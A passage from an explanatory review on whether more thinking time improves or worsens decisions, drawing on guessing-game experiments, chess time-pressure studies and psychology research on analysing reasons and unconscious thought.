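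In one experiment, students who had never heard of the guessing game had three minutes to pick a number from 1 to 100. A student won $10 if her number was the closest to two thirds of the average of the numbers eight earlier students had chosen. She could change her number as often as she liked, and the computer paid her according to the number she held at a randomly chosen second. This gave her a reason to enter her best guess at once and to change it as soon as she had a better one.

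If this method works, a student's number after 30 seconds should match the one she would have chosen under a 30-second deadline. The researchers tested this on separate groups of students who had an ordinary deadline, so only their final number counted.

| | Students | Average number | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline of 30 seconds | 66 | 42.8 | 42 |
| Random payment, number held at 30 seconds | 60 | 41.7 | 42 |
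| Deadline of 180 seconds | 62 | 36.4 | 33 |
| Random payment, number held at 180 seconds | 60 | 36.7 | 33 |

The two methods gave very similar results. Each second was worth less than six cents on average, even to a student with a winning number, but the low stakes do not seem to have made students careless.

The extra two and a half minutes lowered the average by 5 or 6 points. If the eight earlier students, who also had three minutes, chose like the 180-second group, the target was about 24, so the average guess moved toward it. The difference between the two deadline groups has a standard error of about 3.6 points, so chance could explain it, but the very similar fall among students with random payment makes this less likely.

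People used the time differently, which the averages don't show. Agranov and colleagues called a student naive if her chosen number was above 64 at any point after the first 40 seconds. Such a number is a poor choice because two thirds of the average can't exceed 67 even if everybody picks 100, and some lower number always does at least as well. By this definition, 28 of the 60 students were naive.

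| | Naive | Sophisticated |
|---|---|---|
| Average number over the three minutes | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| Average fall per 100 seconds | 1.7 | 4.6 |
| Number of changes | 51 | 9 |
| Time of last change (seconds) | 163 | 97 |

The naive students' numbers averaged close to 50 in each of the three minutes, about what random picking would give. These students kept changing their numbers almost to the end without making much progress. The sophisticated students changed theirs less often, moved to lower numbers and settled earlier.

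Part of this contrast follows from how the groups are defined. A student who picks 80 after 20 seconds and then switches to a lower number counts as sophisticated, while one who picks 80 after 50 seconds counts as naive. This makes the sophisticated group's numbers more likely to fall. However, the difference in how often students changed their minds follows less directly from the definition, and the researchers got similar results with cutoffs of 60 and 90 seconds.

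A researcher who saw only the final choices would have missed most of this. Only about a tenth of the students ended above 64. Three students who finished on 33, the level-1 choice, had reached it in completely different ways, but the researcher would have credited them with the same reasoning.

These results also suggest how slow decisions can be worse even though thinking does no harm. The naive students were the last to settle on a number, so they might well have taken longest if everyone had been free to answer and leave. Their slow answers would then have been poor, even though extra time did not make their numbers worse on average and in fact lowered them slightly.

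Some of the sophisticated students could also have reasoned too many steps ahead and picked a number below the best answer, since a very low number loses if the target is 24. We can't tell from the averages how many did.

Another experiment supports the idea that people learn this game just by thinking about it. Weber (2003) had people make ten guesses without telling them how they had done. Their average guess still fell significantly by the tenth round. But they may also have lowered their guesses because they expected the other players to do so. Agranov and colleagues ruled this out by using opponents who had already made their choices.

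### First ideas and final moves in chess

*The role of intuition and deliberate thinking in experts' superior tactical decision-making* (Moxley et al., 2012) made a similar comparison using tactical chess problems, each with a clear best move. The researchers used an engine to compare the move each player first preferred with the one they finally chose. The final moves were significantly better for both experts and weaker players, on both easy and difficult problems.

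This is direct evidence against the idea that thinking longer usually leads chess players to abandon good moves. Each comparison uses the same player and the same problem, so differences in difficulty can't explain the improvement.

The improvement may overstate how much thinking helps in a normal game, for two reasons. A player who names a move at the start may only mean to examine it first, and she might have picked a better one if she had had to play immediately. Calculation should also help more in problems with a clear tactical solution than in an average position.

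*When do expert decision makers trust their intuition?* (2022) tested chess players on tactical positions, where the consequences are immediate, and strategic ones, where the plans are long-term. Players made a quick choice, then suggested other candidate moves, and then chose the best move. Weaker players had more trouble with tactics than with strategy, especially under time pressure. In a later replication, intuitive choices were no worse than deliberate ones overall, but players again struggled with tactics when they were short of time. This fits Moxley and colleagues' results if thinking improves moves mainly where there is something concrete to calculate.

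### Do experts need the time?

Psychologists have long argued about how much of a chess expert's skill is fast pattern recognition and how much is slow calculation. If the skill is mostly recognition, experts should play almost as well when they have to hurry.

Chabris and Hearst (2003) used a chess engine to count the serious mistakes that the same 23 grandmasters made in hundreds of slow and rapid games. The grandmasters made substantially more blunders in rapid games, and the blunders were larger. Some of the rapid games were played blindfold, meaning the players could not see the board. They blundered no more in these than in other rapid games, so having less time hurt them more than not seeing the board did.

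Because Chabris and Hearst compared the same people in different formats, differences in skill can't explain the result. But the positions differed too, and rapid games can produce messier ones, partly because both players have already made mistakes.

Burns (2004) instead asked how well players' results in five-minute games reflect their overall ratings. Results in these games, which allow less than 5 percent of the normal time, predicted up to 81 percent of the variation in ratings. He concluded that fast processes account for much of the difference between players, but accepted that search matters too.

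Van Harreveld and colleagues (2007) studied games from an online chess server and from world championship matches. They found that differences in skill predicted the winner less well as time limits tightened. They inferred that slow thinking is at least as important for strong players as for weak ones. Sunde and colleagues cite this study as evidence that time pressure benefits stronger players, but its results suggest the opposite.

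Faster games may also be more random. A player rated 200 points above her opponent should score about 76 percent of the points. If both players overlook more in a fast game, more games are decided by luck, and her score may fall to 70 percent even if time pressure harms both players' thinking equally.

Burns, and van Harreveld and colleagues, studied who wins when everybody is short of time, so their results provide little evidence about whether time improves moves. If every player blundered twice as often in blitz, the average score would still be 50 percent. Chabris and Hearst, who counted mistakes, and Moxley and colleagues, who compared first and final moves, provide better evidence, and both studies suggest that more time helps. Russek and colleagues, summarising the wider research, also write that experts and novices both tend to make better moves when they have more time.

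### Where does extra time help most?

Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring resource-rational planning under time pressure in online chess*, found two middlegame positions that had come up thousands of times on Lichess. This let them compare moves in the same position across time formats, from one-minute to fifteen-minute games.

In the first position, which supplied 12,384 moves, the benefit of computation was zero, so a quick look finds the best move. In the second, which supplied 12,786 moves, relying on a quick look lowers a player's chance of winning by about 15 percentage points.

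Players with more time thought longer in both positions, but the increase was much larger in the second. Their moves improved only in the second position, where most of the improvement came from the first increases in time and move quality then levelled off. Comparing players by the time left on their clocks gave similar results.

In the first position, where players' first idea was right, those in slower games did no better or worse on average than those in faster games. If overthinking often led people away from a good first idea, the players with more time should have done worse.

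Weaker players gained the most from extra time in the second position. The weakest fifth of players chose much better moves in slower formats. The strongest fifth also improved, but they had less to gain because they already played quite good moves in the fastest games. In a harder position, the strong players might have gained the most and the weak ones might have failed however long they thought, so this result does not show that experts generally need less time.

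Two positions are a small sample. Players also chose their own format, so those who prefer fifteen-minute games may be more careful than those who prefer one-minute games, and ratings in the two formats may not be comparable. Comparing everyone in the same position does not remove these differences.

Howard compared the same players' three- and five-minute games, which largely avoids mistaking differences between players for the effect of time. Players averaged about 3.7 seconds per move in the three-minute games and took 1.7 seconds longer in the five-minute ones. He estimated that each extra second improved a move by 0.03 pawns, so the added time improved each move by about 0.05 pawns. Over a 40-move game, that is about two pawns, which is often enough to decide the result.

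His averages for whole formats also suggest that the benefit of more time levels off. The table includes only formats with an average rating close to 1,600.

| Format | Average time per move (seconds) | Average loss per move (pawns) |
|---|---|---|
| 15 seconds | 0.5 | 1.75 |
| 1 minute | 1.6 | 1.13 |
| 5 minutes | 6.1 | 0.96 |
| 10 minutes | 10.3 | 1.01 |

The small rise at the end probably isn't meaningful, because these are different groups of players and a few very large blunders can raise an average. But the first extra second went with a far bigger improvement than the last four. Time is also a weak substitute for skill. Howard reports that the worst fifth of players in fifteen-minute games made mistakes at least as large as those of the best fifth in thirty-second games.

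In *Complexity and Choice*, Salant and Spenkuch (2022) looked at hundreds of millions of moves by experienced chess players and found that players chose the best move less often when that move was complex. The effect was smaller for players with more skill or more time, which again suggests that time helps most where a quick look is likely to mislead.

### Thinking further without playing better

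More time does not always lead to better results, even when people use it to plan. Kuperwajs and colleagues describe an experiment by van Opheusden and colleagues (2023) with 4-in-a-row, a board game simpler than chess. The experimenters set different time limits per move and used a computational model to estimate how far ahead people planned. With more time, people planned further ahead but did not play better.

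One possible reason is that people also overlooked more on the board, which cancelled out the benefit of planning. Kuperwajs and colleagues suggest that their chess players avoided the extra oversights because they badly wanted to win. They also suggest that playing strength may be a less sensitive measure than the quality of each move.

The second explanation seems at least as likely. In the chess position where the first idea was right, extra time didn't improve the players' moves. If most positions in a game are like that, a real benefit in the others could be hard to see in the results. But the experiment had one advantage over the online chess data because its participants did not choose their own time limits.

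### The same board with a different clock

A useful experiment would give a player who is about to run out of time the same position again with a full clock. Dziwniel and Lu (2026), in *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess*, did this with a computer model of human players. They trained the model on 1.8 billion Lichess positions to predict people's moves from the board, the players' ratings and the clock.

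Players in the data lost an average of 0.60 pawns per move when they had more than half of their starting time left, and 1.36 pawns when they had less than 5 percent left. Some of this increase must come from harder positions.

The researchers then took 183,426 positions in which a real player was short of time and changed only the model's inputs for the clocks and the pace of the last few moves.

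| | Share of blunders |
|---|---|
| Real players | 11.6% |
| Model with the real clock | 11.4% |
| Model with a comfortable clock | 9.0% |

With plenty of time, the model made about a fifth fewer blunders in the same positions. If people behave as the model predicts, they would still have made most of the blunders they made when short of time, so time pressure matters less than the difficulty of the positions or the players' limited skill.

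This is still a prediction, not an experimental result. The model learned from people whose clocks were full or empty for reasons the researchers didn't control, so it can only reproduce the differences between those people. One of the researchers' figures is labelled "blunders are clock-caused", which is too strong, because they showed only that the model's moves depend on the clock. The comparison also doesn't show whether a fuller clock would help by allowing more thought or by reducing stress.

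### Do hurried players take fewer risks?

A time limit may change the kind of move a player looks for as well as the quality of the move. Carow and Witzig studied this in six chess World Cups between 2013 and 2023, where professionals play knockout matches. If a match is tied, the same two players continue with less time.

Carow and Witzig call a move risky if its consequences depend heavily on how the opponent replies. Suppose one move leaves a player with a 50 percent chance of winning after any sensible reply. Another leaves her with a 30 percent chance if the opponent finds the right reply and 70 percent if he doesn't. If both cases are equally likely, the average is the same, but the second move is riskier. They measured risk from the opponent's best replies to each move, taking into account how likely people are to make mistakes in the resulting positions.

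In one chess study, researchers used the starting time in each format to predict how much time players had left at each point in the game. They did this to avoid relying on time differences that players had created themselves by thinking longer. They found that players chose safer moves when they had less time.

Safer moves aren't necessarily worse. A player with two minutes left may not be able to calculate what follows a risky move, so avoiding it could be sensible. But the effect was particularly strong in games that one player had to win to stay in the competition. Playing safe suits an opponent who needs only a draw, but it is less likely to suit a player for whom a draw is as bad as a loss.

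The method assumes that tiebreaks differ from earlier games only in their time limit. They may also differ in their openings, because players may prepare different ones for a tiebreak. Carow and Witzig compare moves within each game, but this doesn't fully solve the problem, because a different opening can also change how risk develops during the game.

### What does a deadline change besides time?

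A deadline in a game usually applies to everyone, so it changes the problem as well as the time for solving it. Agranov and colleagues found an average of 36.4 with a three-minute deadline and 42.8 with a 30-second deadline. Two thirds of these averages are about 24 and 29, respectively. A player who reasoned perfectly and knew that her opponents had only 30 seconds should therefore choose 29 instead of 24. A researcher who saw only the higher number might conclude that she had thought less.

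An experimenter can avoid this problem by having people play against choices that others have already made, as Agranov and colleagues did. This is much harder to do in a repeated game, where players respond to one another.

The guessing experiment also allows a rough check on whether stress from a deadline affected choices. At the 30-second mark, one group had to finish, while the students with random payment still had two and a half minutes left. The two groups' average choices at that point were almost the same, 42.8 and 41.7, so stress probably had little effect. It could still matter with a 15-second limit, or when a chess clock is about to run out.

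Finally, the deadlines in these games were very short. Suppose a player's chance of winning a round depends on how long she thinks.

| Thinking time | 15 seconds | 30 seconds | 60 seconds | 90 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of winning | 35% | 42% | 44% | 43% |

If a person's chance of making the right decision rises by 9 percentage points between 15 and 60 seconds, then falls by 1 point between 60 and 90, an experiment that compares only 15 seconds with 90 would correctly show a gain of 8 points. It would miss the decline after 60 seconds.

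A deadline also affects only some decisions. In Gill and Prowse's game, a 15-second limit wouldn't change the many quick choices and would shorten the slow ones by very different amounts, so it wouldn't show what happens when a player spends 47 seconds on a choice that usually takes her 27. To find out, an experimenter would have to stop her at random after either 27 or 47 seconds in the rounds where she wants to keep thinking or, as Agranov and colleagues did, pay her for the number she has selected at a random moment.

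## Can extra thinking itself make a decision worse?

Extra thinking makes a decision worse if the same person, facing the same problem, would have chosen better by stopping sooner. In the notation of the washing-machine example, this means that the value of her choice, V(t), falls as she keeps thinking. Slow decisions often turn out badly because they were hard, and a person can waste time on a decision without making it any worse, so neither bad results nor wasted time is enough to show that V(t) fell. Psychologists have suggested several ways it could fall.

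### When does second-guessing do harm?

Someone may have the right answer, begin to doubt it and switch to a wrong one. But doubt also leads people to correct mistakes, so it does harm overall only if they spoil more answers than they correct. Let p be the chance that her first answer is right. If it is right, further thought makes her abandon it with probability a. If it is wrong, further thought leads her to the right answer with probability r. Her chance of being right then changes by

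(1 − p)r − pa.

In the table, a is 10 percent and r is 30 percent.

| First answer right | Gain from corrected mistakes | Loss from abandoned right answers | Final answer right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 15 points | 5 points | 60% |
| 75% | 7.5 points | 7.5 points | 75% |
| 90% | 3 points | 9 points | 84% |

The same habit of second-guessing helps her when her first answers are poor and hurts her when they are good. Doubt therefore doesn't easily explain bad slow decisions, because people tend to be slow on problems they find hard, where their first answers are often wrong. It could still explain them on problems where she is unlikely to correct a mistake. If r is only 5 percent, further thought lowers her chances of ending up with the right answer whenever her first answer is right more than a third of the time.

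A researcher can see which effect is larger by recording people's first and final answers. When Moxley and colleagues did this with chess problems, people's final moves were better than their first ones.

### Reasons that are easy to state

A person may like a jam mainly for its taste but find its texture easier to describe. If she has to explain her preference, she may talk about the texture and then believe her own explanation. Suppose her enjoyment depends 80 percent on taste and 20 percent on texture. One jam scores 8 for taste and 4 for texture, and another scores 5 for taste and 9 for texture. She will enjoy the first more, by 7.2 to 5.8. But if explaining herself raises the weight she puts on texture to 60 percent, the second jam seems better, by 7.4 to 5.6.

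In *Thinking too much*, Wilson and Schooler (1991) tested this idea with 49 students, who tasted five strawberry jams that experts had already ranked for the magazine *Consumer Reports*. Some students analysed why they liked or disliked each jam before rating it. The correlation between each student's ratings and the experts' ranking averaged 0.55 among students who had not analysed their reasons and 0.11 among those who had.

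In a second study, 243 students chose among college courses. Some analysed their reasons, and others evaluated every attribute of every course. Both groups' choices agreed less with expert opinion than those of students who did neither. Wilson and Schooler suggest that evaluating many attributes, unlike analysing reasons, does harm by making people's judgements more moderate, so that the courses seem more alike than they are. This may happen because people find something to like and dislike in every course.

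Agreement with experts is a questionable standard for judging a student's choice of jam, since what matters is whether the student likes it. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) accept that the changed attitudes could be seen as better informed, but they argue that people usually form satisfactory preferences when left alone. They used people's own satisfaction as the standard. People who thought thoroughly before choosing one of five posters were less satisfied afterwards than people who had only looked at them briefly.

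The jam experiment provides causal evidence about one kind of thinking, analysing one's reasons, but weaker evidence about the amount of thinking, because not analysing reasons is different from stopping early. The students' ratings therefore can't fully support the title of JoVE's teaching resource about the experiment, *Thinking Too Much Impairs Decision-Making*. The harm may also depend on the choice. *Does unconscious thought outperform conscious thought on complex decisions?* (Thorsteinson and Withrow, 2009) found no significant difference when people gave reasons before rating several options, though its experiment was small.

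### Does distraction beat deliberation?

In *On Making the Right Choice*, Dijksterhuis, Bos and colleagues (2006) made the much broader claim that people should think carefully about simple choices, such as which oven mitts to buy, but leave complex ones, such as which car to buy, to unconscious thought. By this they meant thought that continues while a person's attention is on something else. They argued that conscious thought can handle only a little information at a time, so someone who deliberates about a complex choice considers only part of what matters and gives some of it too much weight.

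In their first experiment, people read about four imaginary cars, each with either 4 or 12 attributes. The best car's attributes were 75 percent positive. Before choosing, people spent four minutes either thinking about the cars or solving anagrams. Those who thought about the cars usually chose well with 4 attributes but did poorly with 12. Those who solved anagrams did about equally well in both cases. Each of the four groups had only about 20 people.

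Dijksterhuis and colleagues also asked students about things they had recently bought. Students who had thought more about a purchase were more satisfied with it if the product was simple (a correlation of 0.57) and less satisfied if it was complex (−0.56). Each correlation comes from fewer than 20 students. The researchers found a similar pattern among 54 shoppers at a furniture store and a department store.

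These shopping results have the same problem as the chess data. Someone who can't find a sofa she likes may think for weeks and then buy one she doesn't much like. The poor selection of sofas causes both her long deliberation and her disappointment.

The car experiment avoids this problem by assigning people to groups, but it compares deliberating with solving anagrams, not with stopping sooner. Testing the value of stopping also requires a group that chooses immediately, which Rey, Goldstein and Perruchet (2008) added to a similar experiment in *Does unconscious thought improve complex decision making?* The people who chose immediately did as well as the distracted group, and even slightly better, so the distraction seems to have added nothing. If distraction really did beat deliberation, then deliberating made people's choices worse.

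*On making the right choice* (Nieuwenstein, Wierenga and colleagues, 2015) tested the theory with 399 students, far more than in earlier experiments. Supporters of the theory had proposed that distraction helps only under certain conditions, for example when people see pictures of the options and then do a word-search puzzle. The study followed these recommendations.

Each student chose once among four cars and once among four apartments. Every option had 12 attributes, which appeared on the screen for 2.5 seconds each. The best option had nine desirable attributes, two others had six, and the worst had three. Each student did a word-search puzzle for three minutes before one choice and deliberated before the other. Half the students had to deliberate for three minutes, and the rest could stop when they were ready.

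| Before choosing | Students | Chose the best option |
|---|---|---|
| Puzzle for three minutes | 399 | 61.9% |
| Deliberation for three minutes | 202 | 59.4% |
| Deliberation for as long as they liked | 197 | 56.9% |

These differences could easily be due to chance. When the researchers compared only the students' first choices, to match the design of the older experiments, 55.2 percent were right after the puzzle and 55.6 percent after deliberation. This comparison could still miss a difference of up to about 10 percentage points in either direction. But in six earlier experiments by supporters of the theory, 62 percent of people chose the best option after distraction and 31 percent after deliberation. The new study makes an effect of that size very unlikely.

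Nieuwenstein and colleagues also combined 61 published comparisons of distraction and deliberation. Only 16 showed a statistically significant difference, with 12 favouring distraction and 4 deliberation. Those 12 came from small studies. On average, distraction helped by 0.15 standard deviations. After a correction for small studies that probably went unpublished because they found the opposite, the average fell to 0.02, with a confidence interval from −0.10 to 0.14. Such corrections are rough, but the result is consistent with the large experiment. *A critical review and meta-analysis of the unconscious thought effect* (2015) also reports no significant benefit from distraction for doctors' decisions.

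Nieuwenstein and colleagues suggest that three minutes of deliberation made so little difference because people form an opinion while they read about the options and then mostly look for evidence that supports it. If so, both a and r, in the terms used above, would be close to zero. The extra thinking would waste time but wouldn't change the choice.

### What if people have to keep thinking?

The early experiments were also flawed because they changed thinking time and the kind of thinking together. People in the deliberation groups had to think for a fixed number of minutes, even if they were ready to choose after thirty seconds. If they did badly, the cause might have been the enforced delay rather than conscious thought.

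*Boundary Conditions on Unconscious Thought in Complex Decision Making* (Payne, Samper and colleagues, 2008) compared people who could think for as long as they wanted with people who were distracted and people who had to think for a long fixed time. According to *Conscious vs. Unconscious Thought in Making Complicated Decisions*, a summary by the journal's publisher, the Association for Psychological Science, the volunteers chose among four lotteries. In the first experiment, the lotteries had similar payoffs, and the self-paced and distracted groups did about equally well, both better than the fixed-time group. In the second, the payoffs differed a lot, and the self-paced group did better than the distracted group.

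This is more direct evidence for the strong claim than the jam experiment, because the two deliberation groups differed in how long they had to think. According to the publisher's summary, Payne and colleagues think that people with "too much time to think" turned their attention to less relevant information. Easily stated reasons might mislead people about jam in a similar way.

However, the larger experiment by Nieuwenstein and colleagues did not confirm it. Students who could stop whenever they liked took 23 seconds on average. Those who had to deliberate for three minutes reported that they had needed 37 seconds, which left them more than two minutes of extra time. Yet they chose the best option slightly more often than the first group (59.4 against 56.9 percent). The 95 percent confidence interval, calculated from the group sizes, runs from 7 points worse to 12 points better, so the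 extra time could have done some harm, but probably not much.

Both results could be right. The sizes of lottery payoffs may be easier to confuse or forget than whether a car has good mileage, so a long delay may do more damage to a choice among lotteries. Many of the students may also have made up their minds and then waited, since an experimenter can't make people think for the full three minutes they sit in front of a screen.

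Among the students who set their own pace, those who chose wrongly took 25.0 seconds on average, and those who chose correctly took 21.7. The difference could be due to chance, but it has the same direction as in professional chess. Yet students who had to spend much longer on the choice did no worse, so a comparison of times could easily mislead us about whether extra thinking causes worse decisions.

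### Are later ideas worse than the first?

An experienced player has seen thousands of similar situations, so her first idea may be a good one and her later ideas may be worse. These weaker ideas harm her decision only if she compares her ideas poorly. Suppose coaches would give her first idea 70 points, her second 60 and her third 50. If she picks among her ideas at random, she averages 70 points with one idea, 65 with two and 60 with three. If she can compare them accurately, having more ideas does no harm, because she can always go back to the first.

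Johnson and Raab (2003) studied this with 85 handball players. They showed each player video scenes of an attack and froze the picture when the person with the ball had to act. The player named the first action that came to mind, listed other possible actions, and then chose the one they thought was best. Experts judged the quality of the options. Options named earlier tended to be better, and players who came up with fewer options made better and more consistent decisions.

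The order of the ideas is informative, but the link between the number of ideas and the final choice is weaker evidence, because the researchers did not randomly assign how many options each player thought of. A player who understands a scene immediately may see one obvious pass, while a confused player may list four options and choose badly. Her confusion would explain both the long list and the bad choice. Asking for a list may also produce ideas that nobody would consider during a match.

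Klein and colleagues (1995) had chess players think aloud about positions from the middle of games. The first moves the players considered were much better than randomly chosen legal moves. This shows that a skilled player's first idea deserves attention, but not that she should stop there. A typical position has about 30 legal moves, many of them terrible, so her first idea can be far better than a random move and still be worse than what she would find by calculating.

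### Forecasts that take too long

If some thinking is useful and too much is harmful, decisions should be worst when people are either very fast or very slow. Gill and Prowse mention a study by Moritz and colleagues (2014) that found this pattern in a forecasting task without opponents. Moritz and colleagues predicted decision times with a learning model that allowed for differences between individuals. People did worse when they were much faster or much slower than predicted.

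This is a better comparison than one between slow and fast people, because someone who is always slow does not count as unusually slow. It also allows for people getting faster with practice. But the prediction can't account for everything that makes one forecast harder than another for a particular person. A shop manager who usually takes 12 seconds to forecast next week's sales might take 40 seconds after an unexpected jump in sales. Her forecast will probably be worse than usual because she doesn't know whether the jump will last, but it might have been even worse if she had taken only 12 seconds.

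The poor results of very fast forecasts are easier to explain, since people who hurry may overlook information. So the pattern could arise because fast forecasters are careless and slow ones face harder questions, even if nobody thought for too long.

### Do weaker chess players overthink?

Sunde and colleagues write that earlier research, a study by Howard, found weaker players more prone to overthinking. In that study, overthinking means spending more time on a move than it is worth. In the fastest formats, having one less second on the clock hurt the weakest players three to six times as much as another second of thought helped them. The estimated help was still positive, so thinking longer improved these players' moves but used up time they needed for the rest of the game.

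Howard's estimates are averages over many seconds, so the last few seconds of thinking could still have been useless or even harmful. He neither shows nor rules out that weak players sometimes abandon good moves by thinking longer.

In the online games that Anderson and colleagues studied, the blunder rate fell more steeply with extra time on the clock for higher-rated players. This may help explain why weak players spend too long, since a weak player who copies a strong player's habits would get less from each second. But Kuperwajs and colleagues found that weak players gained the most from extra time in the one position where a quick look was misleading, so the pattern probably depends on the position.

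Howard's study controls for difficulty much better than a comparison of slow and fast moves does, because he compares the same players across neighbouring formats. His comparison works as long as the moves in the two formats are equally hard on average.

Howard found little difference between the formats in rough signs of difficulty, such as whether the opponent had just given check or captured a piece, and how many pieces were left. His conclusions were similar when he compared only moves that matched on these signs, although the estimates were less precise.

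A small difference in difficulty could still matter for the overall result. Players took 0.44 seconds longer per move in one-minute games than in 30-second games. By Howard's estimates, the better moves raised their chance of winning by about 0.5 percentage points, while the lost time lowered it by about 0.7. If the positions in one-minute games were harder by an amount worth a quarter of a percentage point per move, that would close the gap. The true gap is probably larger, because Howard's method overstates the gain from the last second of thought. The gap is clearly larger for the weakest players, and only a much bigger difference in difficulty could explain their results.

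Sunde and colleagues found that the loss per minute doesn't vary with players' strength. That is compatible with all this, because they studied only professionals and measured how often slow moves were wrong, not whether the time was worth spending.

### Has anyone shown this in a repeated game?

The best causal evidence that thinking can make a choice worse comes from studies in which people analysed their reasons for choosing things such as jams and courses, with no opponent involved. The evidence on forcing people to deliberate is mixed. Studies of later ideas do not separate the effect of having more ideas from the effect of the confusion that may produce them. The best comparison on doubt comes from chess and favours thinking longer. None of these studies involved players who meet repeatedly and respond to one another. Gill and Prowse studied such players but did not control how long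 they thought.

Trusting reasons too much because they are easy to state could lead a player in a guessing game to choose zero too early, but this is unlikely to be why Gill and Prowse's players lost. A player can explain in one sentence why zero is the equilibrium, while her sense that a particular opponent will stay near 20 may be hard to justify. If Gill and Prowse's players had trusted the argument for zero too much, they should have chosen zero more often when they thought for longer than usual, but they chose it less often.

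Doubt fits their data better, because players who thought for longer than usual were also more likely to raise their numbers from the previous round. A player who had begun to doubt a good low number would raise it, but so would a player who had good reason to expect high numbers from her opponents.

A researcher could test the effect of giving reasons by having players write down why they favour a number before some randomly chosen rounds. Before other rounds, the same players would spend equally long writing about something unrelated. Their opponents would not know which task they had done, so they would have no reason to change their own choices. If players won less often after explaining their choices, the researcher could attribute the difference to the explaining, because the difficulty of the rounds and the time before the choice would be the same on average.
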